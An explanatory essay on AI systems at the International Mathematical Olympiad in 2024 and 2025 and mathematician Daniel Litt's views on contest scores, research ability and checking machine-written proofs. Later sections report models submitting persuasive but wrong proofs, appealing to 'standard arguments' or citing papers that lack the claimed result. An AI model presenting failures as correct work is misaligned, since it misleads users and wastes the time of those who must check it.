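# Daniel Litt on AI results at the International Mathematical Olympiad, 2024 to 2025

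## The 2024 and 2025 olympiad results

Daniel Litt is a mathematician at the University of Toronto who works in algebraic geometry and number theory and comments publicly on what AI can do in mathematics. He wrote a problem for FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics run by the research group Epoch AI. He also tries new models on his own research, and based a talk, *Integrating AI tools into day-to-day mathematical work*, on such experiments. *Daniel Litt on AI and Math* (2026), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, presents him as a sceptic "pushing back at hype". The introduction to Epoch AI's interview with him, *Daniel Litt AI math capabilities could be jagged for a long time*, describes him as "sometimes skeptical and sometimes enthusiastic". This is more accurate, since he credits successes about as readily as he criticises inflated claims.

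Two of the AI results Daniel Litt has commented on come from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a yearly contest for school students. Google DeepMind reached a silver-level score in 2024, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reached gold level in July 2025. The 2024 and 2025 systems worked in very different ways and under different conditions.

### The contest

The IMO was first held in 1959. Each country sends up to six students, and the IMO's *Results* lists 630 contestants from 110 countries in 2025. Contestants sit two papers on two days, each with three problems and a limit of four and a half hours. The problems come from algebra, combinatorics, geometry and number theory, and a full answer is always a written proof, even when the question asks for a number. The problems get harder within each day. Most contestants solve Problems 1 and 4, and in a typical year very few solve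 Problems 3 and 6.

Each problem is worth seven points, for a total of 42. In *IMO 2024 and 2025*, Evan Chen, a grader in both years, describes how the exam is marked (vEnhance, 2025; vEnhance is his online handle). Before the exam, the graders, whom the IMO calls coordinators, solve the problem themselves and write a marking scheme. Afterwards, the graders and the leader of each national team read the scripts, then meet to agree on a mark. Partial credit is scarce. On the problem Chen marked in 2024, most scripts got 0, 1 or 7.

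Medals depend on rank, not on a fixed score. Under the rule reproduced in *Analysis of IMO medal boundary choices* (Myers, 2026), no more than half the contestants get a medal unless two thirds of the jury approve more, and gold, silver and bronze medals are in a ratio of roughly 1:2:3, so about one contestant in twelve wins gold. The gold threshold therefore changes with the difficulty of the exam. It was 29 in 2024, when 58 of 609 contestants won gold, and 35 in 2025, when 72 of 630 did. A score of 28 would have won gold in 2021, when the threshold was 24, but would have barely earned silver in 2025.

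### 2024: proofs in a formal language

In 2024 Google DeepMind chose to use formal proofs rather than natural-language ones. A formal proof is code in a language such as Lean, where a computer checks every step, whereas a natural-language proof is ordinary mathematical prose that a reader has to check. The company's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) explains that a language model working in prose has far more text to learn from but can produce steps that look plausible and are wrong, and that Lean catches the wrong steps but people have written very little mathematics in it.

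AlphaGeometry 2 took the geometry problem in 2024 and AlphaProof took the rest. For both systems, people first translated the problems into formal language by hand, which took considerable work for Problem 5. In that problem, a snail named Turbo has to cross a grid with hidden monsters in it, and the task is to find the smallest number of attempts that is always enough. Anyone can follow the question without knowing mathematics, but stating it in Lean requires defining an attempt, what Turbo knows after it, and a strategy as a function that turns this knowledge into the next attempt. Lemmata's *AlphaProof and the IMO*, a blog post that works through AlphaProof's solutions, reports that the DeepMind team apparently needed more than a day to formalize it.

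Once the translators had finished, AlphaProof worked without human help. Many olympiad problems ask the contestant to find an answer before proving it ("determine all pairs of positive integers for which..."). The translators left that answer blank, as Wieser confirmed in *IMO results from Google DeepMind* (2024), a discussion where members of the AlphaProof team took questions from Lean users. Google's language model Gemini proposed candidate answers, possibly a hundred or so per problem, and AlphaProof tried to prove or disprove the statement with each one filled in.

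The search adapts methods from AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that taught itself chess, shogi and Go. Here, a move is a step in a Lean proof, and a win is a complete proof that Lean verifies. A neural network estimates which next steps look promising, and a tree search explores them several moves ahead. The network then trains on every proof the search finds, which helps the system solve harder problems.

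This takes an enormous stock of practice problems. DeepMind got them by autoformalization, using a version of Gemini to translate about a million problems from ordinary mathematical prose into the formal language Lean. The full method appeared in *Nature* in November 2025, and the press release for that paper, Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), puts the number of formal statements at 80 million, presumably because each problem yielded many versions. The automatic translations did not always match the originals, but as Lemmata points out, this hardly matters for training, because AlphaProof could still practise proving or disproving a mistranslated problem. On the exam, AlphaProof had to solve the exact problem set, so the problems were translated by hand.

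AlphaProof also continued training during the contest. When it could not solve a problem, it generated variations, tried to prove them, and updated its network on the proofs it found, until it fully solved the original problem or the team gave up. Students who are stuck also try a slightly different question first, but they don't have three days to do it, as AlphaProof did.

*Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2* (Chervonyi, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) describes a different design, which combines a symbolic engine with a language model. The engine starts from the facts in the problem and applies a fixed set of rules until it can derive nothing new. If the derived facts include the statement to be proved, the proof is complete. Hard geometry problems often need a point or line that is missing from the figure, so if the engine fails, the language model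 proposes an extra point and the engine runs again. Several of these searches run in parallel and share the facts they establish. The team tested the system on 50 problems made from all the IMO geometry questions from 2000 to 2024. The engine alone solved 16, and the full system solved 42, slightly more than the 40.9 the team gives for an average gold medallist.

Problem 4 from 2024 shows how the language model and the engine divide the work. The problem asks for a proof that two angles in a figure add up to 180 degrees. The language model proposed a point E on the line from the corner B to the centre I of the inscribed circle, chosen to make AEB a right angle. Adding E creates many pairs of similar triangles, and the engine could then deduce the rest. The system took 19 seconds after receiving the translated problem.

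AlphaProof solved Problems 1, 2 and 6. Problem 6 was the hardest on the paper, and only five contestants solved it. AlphaProof's proof of it is nothing like a human one. As far as Lemmata could tell, it works through a very long set of cases without establishing anything general about the functions in question. The Lean users found odder things in the proof of Problem 2. It opens with an induction on the number 12, but the base case contains the whole substantive argument and the induction step is trivial. The proof is still valid, since an unnecessary step passes Lean's check as long as it follows logically.

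Problems 3 and 5, both in combinatorics, remained unsolved. Timothy Gowers, a Fields Medalist, and Joseph Myers, who chaired that year's problem selection committee, graded the solutions to the other four by the IMO's rules and gave each full marks. The total was 28 points, one short of gold. A student might have earned the missing point with a partial solution to Problem 3 or 5, but a search that rewards only complete proofs is poorly suited to earning partial credit.

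The time the systems took is a bigger caveat than the missing point. They solved one problem within minutes but took up to three days on the others, while students get nine hours for the entire exam. In the Wieser discussion, Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician and prominent Lean user, asked whether anyone can claim a silver medal on those terms. He thought the students would have solved far more problems if they had been given three days. He still congratulated the team a few minutes later.

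### 2025: proofs in prose

Google DeepMind also said in its 2024 announcement that it had tried a natural-language system on the same six problems. It called the results promising but gave no score. A year later, the natural-language approach had replaced the formal one. OpenAI announced a gold-level score on 19 July 2025, and Google DeepMind announced one two days later. Both used reasoning models, which are language models that work through a problem at length before they answer. The models read the official problem statements and wrote their proofs in ordinary mathematical prose, within the contest's time limit and without tools or internet access. Both solved Problems 1 to 5 but failed on Problem 6, scoring 35, exactly the gold threshold.

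OpenAI chose the graders for its own entry. According to the announcement by the OpenAI researcher Alexander Wei, reproduced in *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad* (Willison, 2025), three former IMO medallists graded each proof independently, and a score became final once all three agreed. Wei and a colleague, Noam Brown, described the training only in general terms. Wei credited general-purpose reinforcement learning (training by reward) and more computing at the time of answering. Brown wrote that it "isn't an IMO-specific model" and that it thinks for hours, whereas earlier reasoning models had taken seconds or minutes. The model was experimental, and OpenAI did not plan to release anything of that mathematical strength for several months, but it published the proofs so others could check them.

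*Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (Luong and Lockhart, 2025) gives more detail about Google DeepMind's preparation. The model could explore several approaches at once and combine them before settling on an answer, and it had extra training on multi-step reasoning and theorem proving. The team also gave it access to a selection of good solutions to mathematics problems and included some general hints on approaching IMO problems in its instructions. So this model had some preparation specific to the contest, while OpenAI says its own model had none. It is hard to say how much the preparation helped. Contestants also study old solutions, some of them for thousands of hours, but they can't take the solutions into the exam, and the announcement doesn't make clear whether the model could.

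The IMO's own coordinators graded Google DeepMind's solutions and, according to the company, applied the same criteria as for the students. Gregor Dolinar, the IMO's president, confirmed the 35 points and said the graders found the solutions clear and mostly easy to follow. According to a note at the foot of the announcement, the IMO confirmed that the answers were complete and correct but did not validate the model or the process behind them. One of that year's graders, writing in *IMO 2025* (2025), objected even to the words "officially graded".

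OpenAI had no such arrangement with the IMO. In a second post, which shares its title with Google's announcement, Willison (2025) quotes Brown as saying that the IMO had written to OpenAI about two months earlier to offer a version of the contest in Lean. By Brown's account, OpenAI declined because it was working on reasoning in natural language, and nobody approached it about a natural-language option.

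vEnhance counts 45 contestants who scored 35 in 2025, the same as the two models, which leaves 27 of the 72 gold medallists above them. He found Problems 1 to 5 "surprisingly accessible". Problem 3 should have been one of the two hard ones, but he had a full solution on paper about an hour after getting up at five in the morning. He normally counts himself lucky to solve a problem of that rank in four and a half hours. He calls Problem 6 "brutal". It asks for the smallest number of rectangular tiles needed to cover a 2025 by 2025 grid except for exactly one square in each row and column. Six of the 630 contestants got full marks on it, and only 55 others got any points.

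The 2025 paper therefore gave only a rough measure of the models' limit, because it had five problems within reach of a strong contestant, one within reach of almost nobody, and none in between. It is also hard to compare with the 2024 paper, on which AlphaProof solved the hardest problem but missed an easier one. All three problems that the AI systems failed to solve over the two years were in combinatorics. Litt asked whether the models had submitted wrong answers to 2025 Problem 6.

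| | Google DeepMind, 2024 | OpenAI, 2025 | Google DeepMind, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | Translations by hand into formal language | Official problem statements | Official problem statements |
| Form of proof | Formal | Natural language | Natural language |
| Time | Minutes for one problem, up to three days for others | Two sessions of 4.5 hours | Within the 4.5-hour limit |
| Graders | Timothy Gowers and Joseph Myers | Three former IMO medallists, engaged by OpenAI | IMO coordinators |
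| Problems solved | 1, 2, 4 and 6 | 1 to 5 | 1 to 5 |
| Score out of 42 | 28 (gold from 29) | 35 (gold from 35) | 35 (gold from 35) |

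## What Litt thought the results showed about research ability

Litt gave his main reaction in a short thread on X on 20 July 2025, between the two companies' announcements. Willison (2025) copied the first part to his blog. Litt called an AI tool that gets gold at the IMO "obviously immensely impressive". He then asked whether this meant that mathematics was "solved", and whether an AI-generated proof of the Riemann hypothesis was clearly on the horizon, and answered "Obviously not." The hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of the prime numbers, dates from 1859 and was still open at the time.

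His main reason was that IMO contestants have an average of 1.5 hours per problem, while good research takes months or years. Litt cited two of his own papers as examples. A recent one solved a problem he had been thinking about since 2017, and another was 94 pages of very dense mathematics written for experts.

Litt didn't claim to know for sure what prevents AI from doing good research autonomously, but he listed long context, long-term planning, consistency, unclear rewards and a lack of training data as possible obstacles. Context, planning and consistency matter because research takes a long time. Over six months, a mathematician has to keep track of failed attempts, worked examples and half-proved lemmas, decide what to try next and avoid building on an early mistake. Rewards and data matter for training models. A grader can mark a contest proof in hours, but it may take years to find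 out whether a new definition was worth making. Published papers are also imperfect training data because, as Litt later told Epoch AI, they convey their authors' understanding poorly.

Litt thought that many of the obstacles that keep AI from doing mathematical research also keep it from doing other jobs. In the Epoch AI interview, he acknowledged that his own work involves more "lying back on my couch and staring at the wall" than most, but said it has pretty much the same ingredients as other jobs.

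Litt wrote in the thread that some or all of the obstructions might soon be overcome, or might have been already, since outsiders knew little about the labs' best internal models. He warned only against "over-indexing on recent (amazing) progress". It wasn't clear to him that the rest was "only" an engineering problem, but he thought it pretty likely that many or all of the obstructions would be overcome within his career. Litt turned 37 that year, so this could mean anywhere from a few years to a few decades. He has since shortened his estimate, as Marginal Revolution reports.

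Litt also defended the result against people who belittled it. When a commenter on X wrote that IMO problems aren't particularly hard, since they are meant for high school students and anyone with a decent university education should be able to solve most of them, Litt called this "nonsense". He replied that the vast majority of strong mathematics majors can't solve five of the six problems, because doing so is a specific skill that a degree doesn't really teach. David White, who considers himself a professional mathematician, wrote that weekend that he didn't think he could solve a single one.

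This makes the scores more impressive but also harder to interpret. If good mathematicians can do research without being able to solve olympiad problems, models may also have one of these skills without the other.

### From 100 minutes to months

Alexander Wei of OpenAI also used time to explain the result, but he drew a more optimistic lesson from it. His announcement, reproduced in *openai claims imo gold medal*, listed the time top humans need per problem on four mathematics tests: about 0.1 minutes for GSM8K (school word problems), 1 minute for MATH (competition problems), 10 minutes for AIME (an American contest with whole-number answers), and 100 minutes for the IMO. Wei called this progress in "reasoning time horizon", the length of task, measured in human time, that a model can complete.

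He also claimed progress on unclear rewards, one of the obstructions on Litt's list. An IMO proof runs to several pages and is hard to check, so OpenAI had to go beyond training on problems with clear-cut, verifiable answers. Wei's colleague Noam Brown thought AI was close to contributing substantially to scientific discovery, and another colleague, Sheryl Hsu, wrote that she wouldn't be surprised if models were deriving new theorems by the next year.

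The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz called Litt's points "entirely fair" but asked why anyone would expect the scaling to stop at 100 minutes. He granted that a model that can solve 100-minute problems can't necessarily solve 10,000-minute ones. But he argued that the steps probably get easier as the tasks get longer, and that a system that could handle a million minutes of work could probably handle a billion without fundamental changes, given enough time.

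A simple calculation illustrates the size of the gap, though it is not a forecast. If a research project takes 1,000 hours, or about six months of full-time work, the time horizon would have to double about 9.4 times to get there from 1.5 hours. Wei's series, from 0.1 to 100 minutes, covers almost exactly ten doublings, so by this measure AI had already come slightly further than it still had to go. If the horizon doubled every six months, the rest would take a little under five years.

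The calculation assumes that a six-month problem differs from a 90-minute problem only in how long it takes to solve. Litt has doubts about this. When Epoch AI asked him whether he liked human solving time as a measure of difficulty, he said "not really", although he had relied on it in his own thread. A professional mathematician might need longer than a good student for an IMO problem, because the professional would fiddle around and wouldn't have the same motivation. Contest problems also call for a limited set of techniques, whereas in research you can try anything.

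Calendar time is an even worse guide. Litt told Epoch AI about a problem he first met in a talk in 2016. He got nowhere, kept it in mind and solved it in 2024. The solution relied partly on a 2023 result by other mathematicians. He said that if he had spent 100 years on the problem alone, he might never have known that this result was relevant. He thinks a person who works on one problem in isolation eventually gets diminishing returns. If the same is true of AI systems, Mowshowitz's step from a million minutes to a billion is harder than it sounds.

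AI systems can look up new papers, but Litt said that the models of the time could not do much with a new mathematical object after reading about it. A mathematician tries to "make friends with it" by working out examples and special cases until some intuition develops. His example was Gestalten, a new kind of space from a theory that the mathematician Peter Scholze is developing. A model could find the paper, but Litt thought developers would have to train a new model before it could really work with the idea. Learning each new object this way would be very expensive.

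Greg Burnham, a researcher at Epoch AI and one of the interviewers, saw a tension between Litt's claim that models lack good ideas and his claim that they might become good at mathematics once they could work on any task for six months. Litt agreed. He thinks there is a continuum between applying a known technique and inventing a new one, since a new technique is arguably a combination of a hundred old things. He rarely has a brilliant idea out of nowhere, and usually has to "marinate in the problem for months" first. So time is one ingredient of good ideas, but he couldn't say whether it is the only one. If it is, longer time horizons should eventually produce research; otherwise, counting how often those horizons double leaves out something Litt couldn't identify.

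### Buzzard and Burnham on the gold medals

Kevin Buzzard, who had questioned the silver medal in 2024, doubted that contest skill would carry over to research at all. Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren’t Impressed* quotes him as saying that when he arrived at Cambridge as an undergraduate with an IMO gold medal, he was "in no position to help any of the research mathematicians there". Contest problems need only high school techniques, whereas research needs a deep understanding of modern ideas. Buzzard called it a big open question whether machines would progress from contest problems to research.

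Even the makers of the OpenAI model seem to have accepted that much progress was still needed. The summary of a Sequoia Capital podcast with them, *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*, mentions a "humbling gap" between competition problems and real research breakthroughs.

Buzzard's comparison is imperfect because, as a new undergraduate, he hadn't yet learned the mathematics that the researchers around him were using, whereas a language model has read a great deal of it. Contest-level skill is also more useful in research than his story suggests. In the Epoch AI interview, Litt said the open problems that AI had solved by then were at about the level of a low-tier or mid-tier IMO problem. Such problems can stay open because hardly anyone has tried them. Litt said that in some specialised areas, perhaps ten people know what the words in the problem mean.

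Burnham argued more narrowly in Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) that the 2025 exam happened to be a poor test. Evan Chen rates the difficulty of olympiad problems on a scale where 25 is medium, 40 is hard and 50 is "brutal". He rated Problems 1 to 5 in 2025 at 5, 20, 25, 15 and 15, and Problem 6 at 50. AI systems had already solved problems rated above 25. In May 2025 Google announced that its Deep Think model had solved a problem rated 30 from the American national olympiad, and the hardest problem AlphaProof solved in 2024 was rated 40. Because the 2025 exam had no problems rated between 25 and 50, the new models had no chance to show whether they had caught up with AlphaProof.

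Burnham also read the proofs, looking for signs of creativity, and found none. Problem 3 gives a divisibility condition that holds for all positive integers, and the models solved it as people do, by the obvious approach of plugging in prime numbers. Problem 1 is about covering a triangular array of points with lines. People solve it by noticing that, in any array above a certain size, one of the lines has to run along a side of the triangle. Removing that side leaves a smaller triangle of the same shape, so it is enough to check the case of size three. Chen explains the step from one size to the next in a sentence, while the models needed paragraphs of algebra. Burnham guesses that they can't picture the smaller triangle and have to reach the same conclusion with symbols.

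Litt did consider the models' reliability a real achievement. With one submission per problem, they produced five proofs without a logical gap. The publicly available Gemini 2.5 Pro was less reliable. When the testing project MathArena gave it four attempts at each problem, it solved Problem 3 and earned significant partial credit on Problems 4 and 5. Reliability is close to what Litt meant by consistency, although staying consistent for an hour and a half is a much smaller feat than staying consistent for months.

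Before the contest, Burnham published forecasts for Epoch AI. He gave a 60% chance that at least one language model would solve three problems. He gave only a 5% chance that a language model would either show real creativity or solve Problem 3 or 6, but two models solved Problem 3. He defends his forecast by saying this Problem 3 was unusually easy, since over 15% of contestants solved it, a higher share than for any Problem 3 in the previous ten years. That explains much of the miss, but he also admitted on X that he hadn't expected language models to get better at proofs so soon. He therefore learned something about speed and reliability from the IMO, but not whether models could solve problems that need a new idea.

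### Knowledge in place of reasoning

Litt later gave a more general reason to be careful with test scores. He told Epoch AI that the same question can test different things in a person and in a model.

A person who tackles a hard problem knows only a little of the mathematical literature. They have to think of an intermediate result that would let them finish the proof, judge whether it is plausible, and then prove it or look it up. This takes a lot of reasoning, even if somebody else proved the result decades ago. A model that has memorised the literature already knows that the result exists, so it can skip much of this work. It gets the same mark, but the mark is weaker evidence of its ability to reason.

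Litt's example was FrontierMath, the benchmark he wrote a problem for. He said that any person who scored as well on it as the best models would probably be a very successful researcher, but the models were not. He concluded that such benchmarks mostly measure knowledge.

Burnham had some data on this from FrontierMath, whose problems are rated for how much background knowledge, careful calculation and creativity they need. Gemini 2.5 Deep Think did worse on problems with higher ratings for background and calculation, but its scores didn't correlate with the creativity ratings. Burnham said that GPT-5 and other models had the same pattern. This fits Litt's view that the scores depend largely on knowledge, though it fits less well with the idea that a model has memorised everything, since such a model shouldn't do worse when a problem needs obscure background. Litt suggested that Gemini might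 know less about advanced topics, but that wouldn't explain the other models' results. The creativity ratings may also be poor, because problem writers find it hard to judge what is creative.

The argument applies less directly to the IMO than to FrontierMath. Olympiad problems need little background, and the organisers try to avoid ones that an obscure theorem would settle. A contestant who has trained for years also knows most of the standard methods. The point about techniques may carry over, because contest mathematics has a finite set of them. Litt thinks the real advance of reasoning models was that they learned to apply well-known techniques very reliably, which had surprised him. This skill would be enough for a gold medal in a year like 2025, but not for research that needs a new technique.

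Models are also much better at some kinds of mathematics than others. When Litt gave them a question in combinatorics, they made a real attempt to solve it. In algebraic geometry, his own field, they mostly looked for the statement or something close to it in the literature, then added a step or two of reasoning. A graduate student with the same knowledge would do far more with it. Litt said this was "just based on vibes", but if he is right, a good result on contest problems is a poor guide to what a model can do in his field.

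He also said he would change his mind if AI produced an interesting new definition, a good question or conjecture, the beginnings of a theory, or a technique with no clear precursor in the literature. An IMO exam can't test for most of these, because it gives contestants the questions and definitions.

### AlphaProof and 2024 Problem 6

No public comment by Litt from July 2024 on AlphaProof's silver-level result has turned up, but he discussed AlphaProof's hardest proof in the Epoch AI interview.

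2024 Problem 6 concerns functions f on the rational numbers. For every x and y, at least one of two equations has to hold:

f(x + f(y)) = f(x) + y or f(f(x) + y) = x + f(y).

The task is to find the greatest number of different values that f(r) + f(−r) can take, which is 2. Lemmata sketches how a person might start. Setting x and y to 0 gives f(f(0)) = f(0). With some more work you can show that f never takes the same value twice, and therefore that f(0) = 0. Setting y = −f(x) then shows that f has an inverse, and that f(−x) = −f⁻¹(x). So the question becomes how many values f(r) − f⁻¹(r) can take. One is 0, and the harder remainder of the proof shows that there can be at most one other.

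AlphaProof's case-by-case proof uses none of this and just applies the two equations over and over. The IMO's guide for graders has seven solutions, and according to Burnham's post for Epoch AI, none looks like AlphaProof's. He suspected that most mathematicians would consider this kind of grinding a dead end for interesting problems. Lemmata suggests the proof took this form because, as far as anyone knows, AlphaProof's training rewarded ugly proofs as much as elegant ones.

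Litt takes a more favourable view of grinding. In the interview, before Burnham brought up AlphaProof, he said that an open problem solved by grinding still counts as solved, as long as people had seriously tried it before. "The ability to grind is a valuable skill as a mathematician," he said. He thinks people are wrong to dismiss the proof of the four colour theorem, which relies on a computer to check a huge number of cases. Many of the great mathematicians of the 18th and 19th centuries excelled at calculation, and a pocket calculator can now do much of what they did.

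Burnham replied that this was fair for doing mathematics but not for forecasting what AI will be able to do. He asked what we should conclude if an AI system solves an open problem the way AlphaProof solved 2024 Problem 6, with a proof that looks boring. Litt answered that sometimes you don't know a problem is easy until you have solved it. He and Aaron Landesman had solved a 40-year-old problem the year before, and the solution turned out not to be that interesting. He suggested waiting five years to see how many new results use a proof's ideas. One proof of a conjecture over finite fields easily passes this test because it introduced the polynomial method, which has been hugely influential. Litt said of a grind solution to Problem 6 that "nothing is going to come out of that idea".

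The test is harsh for any contest solution, since the seven in the graders' guide probably won't lead to new mathematics either. But Litt sees his job as understanding things, and treats a proof as a check on his understanding. The human proofs are still better than AlphaProof's by that standard. Readers learn from them that f has an inverse and how that inverse relates to f(−x), but learn little from AlphaProof's cases beyond the answer.

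## Litt's questions about wrong answers and the checking of proofs

Lean had checked AlphaProof's long case-by-case proof, so its correctness was not in doubt. The 2025 models wrote their proofs in prose, where a wrong proof can look just like a right one. On 21 July 2025, a day after his first thread, Litt asked on X whether the gold-level models had submitted incorrect answers to 2025 Problem 6. He considered this important for forecasting how useful new models would be to mathematicians.

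An AI model that hands in a wrong proof at the Olympiad scores almost the same as one that hands in nothing. A blank page gets 0 out of 7, and a wrong proof usually does too but occasionally earns a point, so a contestant should always hand something in. But when a mathematician uses the same model at work, somebody has to read whatever it produces.

Litt argued that because natural-language proofs take time to check, a tool that presents its failures as proofs can take up more of its user's time than it saves. He also worried that models might learn to write persuasive mathematics faster than they learn to write correct mathematics, which would make the remaining errors harder to find. Formal checking would catch these errors, but he thought it was far off in his own field.

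His evidence came from arXiv, the site where mathematicians post papers before publication. Nine papers posted there since 15 June mentioned the Hodge conjecture, and he judged seven of them to be nonsense. The conjecture is an open problem in algebraic geometry, and its statement is so technical that cranks used to leave it alone. Litt later told Epoch AI that 12 or 13 papers with the conjecture in the title or abstract appeared in September and October 2025, and that all but one were nonsense. Perhaps six people had posted more than one. He used to spot such a paper in ten seconds, but now he needs a few minutes. He had to read to the middle of the worst one, because its introduction was reasonable and even interesting.

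Litt can't prove that language models wrote these papers and is judging by their style. The counts are small, and they depend on what people are willing to post as well as on how often models get proofs wrong. Peter Woit, who reported the finding in his blog post *Various and Sundry*, expected the same trouble in theoretical physics. He thought language models could probably write worthless papers that are hard to distinguish from much of what is already on arXiv.

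Litt described a worse case to Epoch AI, in which a graduate student gets stuck and has a model write the proof of a key step, and the proof is nonsense. The paper may be 99% correct and still have no value. People have always published wrong papers, but writing one used to take more effort. Referees already receive more papers than they can read carefully, which Litt blames largely on academic incentives. He hopes models will also help check papers.

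### What the models did with Problem 6

In answer to Litt's question, Alexander Wei of OpenAI wrote that the model "knew" it didn't have a correct solution, and that this ability was one of the "early signs of life" that had made the team excited about its line of research. He didn't want to go into detail about the setup, so it isn't clear whether the model itself gave up or another part of the system rejected its attempts, though the difference may not matter to a user. This was a single, extremely hard problem, so we can't infer from it how often the model would mistake a bad proof for a good one.

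It is less clear what Google DeepMind's model did on Problem 6. Luong and Lockhart report that the IMO's confirmation covers the company's "submitted answers". Taken literally, this means the model submitted no wrong answer to that problem, but the phrase may refer only to the five problems it solved.

### A worked example

An example with invented numbers shows why Litt cared about this. Suppose a mathematician needs 100 lemmas and takes 6 hours to prove each one, or 4 hours to check somebody else's proof. Without help, the job takes 600 hours.

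Now suppose a tool can prove 50 of the lemmas. If it admits that it failed on the rest, the mathematician spends 200 hours checking its proofs and 300 hours proving the other lemmas, for a total of 500. If it submits 50 wrong proofs instead, the mathematician has to check all 100, which takes 400 hours, and still has 300 hours of proving to do. The total is 700 hours, so the mathematician would have been better off without the tool.

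In general, a tool that never reports failure saves time only if its success rate is higher than the checking time divided by the proving time. Here that ratio is 4/6, so the tool would have to prove at least 67 of the 100 lemmas. A tool that proves only 50 would break even if it reported half of its failures. If Lean could do all the checking without taking up any of the mathematician's time, the total with that tool would be 300 hours whether or not it reported any failures.

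In practice, a reader may find the error in a wrong proof on the first page, or may miss it, and can then lose far more than four hours. Litt gives an example from a paper he wrote with Krämer and Maculan. They knew that the rank of a certain map was either 50 or 51, but couldn't rule out 51 after an hour or two of trying, and no model could do so unaided. The three mathematicians then worked out some examples, guessed a geometric explanation and asked Google's Gemini Deep Think to prove or disprove it. The model's argument was essentially correct. But many other attempts to improve the paper this way failed and left them with dozens of pages of incorrect arguments, "difficult and unpleasant to sort through". The paper didn't need the improved result, and Litt calls this kind of help a luxury good.

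### Tao's objection and the early announcement

Terence Tao, a Fields Medalist, raised a different problem that same weekend. He asked readers to imagine a human team competing under altered IMO rules. The students might get several days per problem, use textbooks and computer algebra, or work together with hints from their team leader. The leader might submit only the best of the students' six solutions, or quietly withdraw the team if none was good enough. Students who might not reliably win bronze under the normal rules could then reach gold.

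Tao concluded that it is unsafe to compare AI models with each other or with the contestants unless someone other than the entrants controls the test. He said that he wouldn't comment on self-reported results whose methods the company hadn't disclosed before the contest, and that he didn't mean any particular result.

Tao was asking what a score means, while Litt wanted to know what working with the model would be like. Their concerns can seem to conflict, because Litt's reasoning implies that a model is more useful if it withholds a bad proof, but Tao warned that results look too good when failed entrants go unreported. A developer can meet both concerns by withholding the proof and reporting the failure, as OpenAI did for Problem 6.

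Tao returned to the subject in a lecture at the 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, quote his complaint that "successes are announced and failures are not", and that companies often don't disclose the number of attempts or the computing used. In response, they tested five models on a fixed set of 68 open problems from the mathematician Paul Erdős's collection, with a budget of $300 per problem. They report every result, which deals with Tao's complaint, and they require answers in Lean, so nobody has to read a wrong proof. The best model solved 3%.

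People also argued about the timing of OpenAI's announcement. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, said his company had waited because the IMO's board asked all the labs to hold their results until independent experts had verified them and the students had received their acclaim. A coordinator for Problem 6 said the jury and coordinators generally found OpenAI's announcement rude and inappropriate. Noam Brown replied that OpenAI had consulted a board member, who asked it only to wait until after the award ceremony, which it did. People also disagreed about how long the other companies had agreed to wait. The dispute was mainly about courtesy to the students, though by announcing early OpenAI also went ahead without the IMO's own grading.

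### First Proof

In February 2026 a group of mathematicians ran a test much closer to the situation Litt had in mind. *First Proof* (2026) poses ten questions, essentially lemmas, that came up in the authors' research. The authors had already proved the answers but posted them online only in encrypted form. They invited anyone to try the questions with AI before they released the answers a week later. This tested only the last and best-defined stage of research, when somebody has already found the right question.

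Litt had weakly expected AI to solve two or three of the ten problems. Across everyone's attempts, it solved between six and eight. The count is inexact because this round was an informal experiment. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) explains that the organisers neither graded the solutions nor verified how much people had helped the models.

Litt had underestimated the models, but many of the proofs were wrong, as he had feared. Scientific American described the vast majority of the submissions as apparently "very convincing nonsense". Experts began to question some of the more credible ones almost as soon as the organisers released the answers. Judging whether a proof is original is even harder, and Litt told the magazine that "nothing in math is totally without precedent".

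OpenAI also misjudged one of its own proofs. It published attempts at all ten problems on 14 February and initially thought that its proof for problem 2 was likely correct. It withdrew that judgement in *First Proof submissions* (2026) after reading the official commentary and other people's analysis, but still thought that at least five of the other proofs had a high chance of being correct. That is about one mistake in six among the proofs it vouched for. OpenAI had every reason to check its work carefully because the test was public, so an ordinary user would probably do worse.

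Litt did notice that GPT 5.2, an OpenAI model from December 2025, regularly admitted that it had failed, an improvement on the company's o3, released in April 2025, which almost never did. This is only his impression, but in the worked example, admitting failure more often brings the total down from 700 hours towards 500.

### Newer evidence

First Proof's second round, in June 2026, was much stricter. The organisers ran four AI systems themselves, and about 30 expert referees graded the solutions without knowing which system had written them. At least one system produced a passing solution to seven of the ten problems. Abouzaid and colleagues report that the solutions tended to treat routine steps in meticulous detail and gloss over the hardest ones. Some appealed to "standard arguments" at the crucial point, or cited papers that don't contain the claimed result. Litt had worried about this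 sort of persuasive prose. A careless reader will find plenty of correct detail and may not notice that the main step is missing.

The rules called for ten solutions from every system, and only one was missing, because of a technical fault. No system made substantial progress on the fourth problem, but the referees still had to read four attempts at it.

The round also gives a rough idea of how long checking takes. The referees met for two days and wrote at least two reports on each of the 39 solutions. If they did all the work at the meeting, a report took about six hours on average. The people who contributed the problems had often needed far longer to solve them, with one problem taking four to five weeks and another four to five months. If checking a proof takes six hours and finding one takes four weeks of full-time work, a tool that always offers a proof would save time even if only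 about 4% of its proofs were right. So Litt's worry applies most to small lemmas, which take about as long to prove as to check. On a hard problem, it is worth reading quite a few wrong proofs to get a right one, provided you can tell them apart.

For the third round, in October 2026, First Proof (2026) introduced negative scores so that a wrong answer would score worse than no answer. According to *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of AI for formal mathematics, a blank or an openly partial solution scored zero for correctness. The best system, ProofCouncil, got nine of the ten problems right. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, used directly, got seven. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reports that Anthropic's entry, Siege, declined five problems and got three right.

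Siege did what Litt had asked for, at least in form. But only three of the five solutions it submitted were correct, a slightly lower rate than GPT-6 Astra's over all ten problems. Other systems solved every problem that Siege declined. These numbers are too small to rank the two systems, but they show that a system can decline problems often without being good at telling when it is wrong. The open-weight entry, Humanize, made major errors in every solution it submitted, even though wrong answers carried a penalty.

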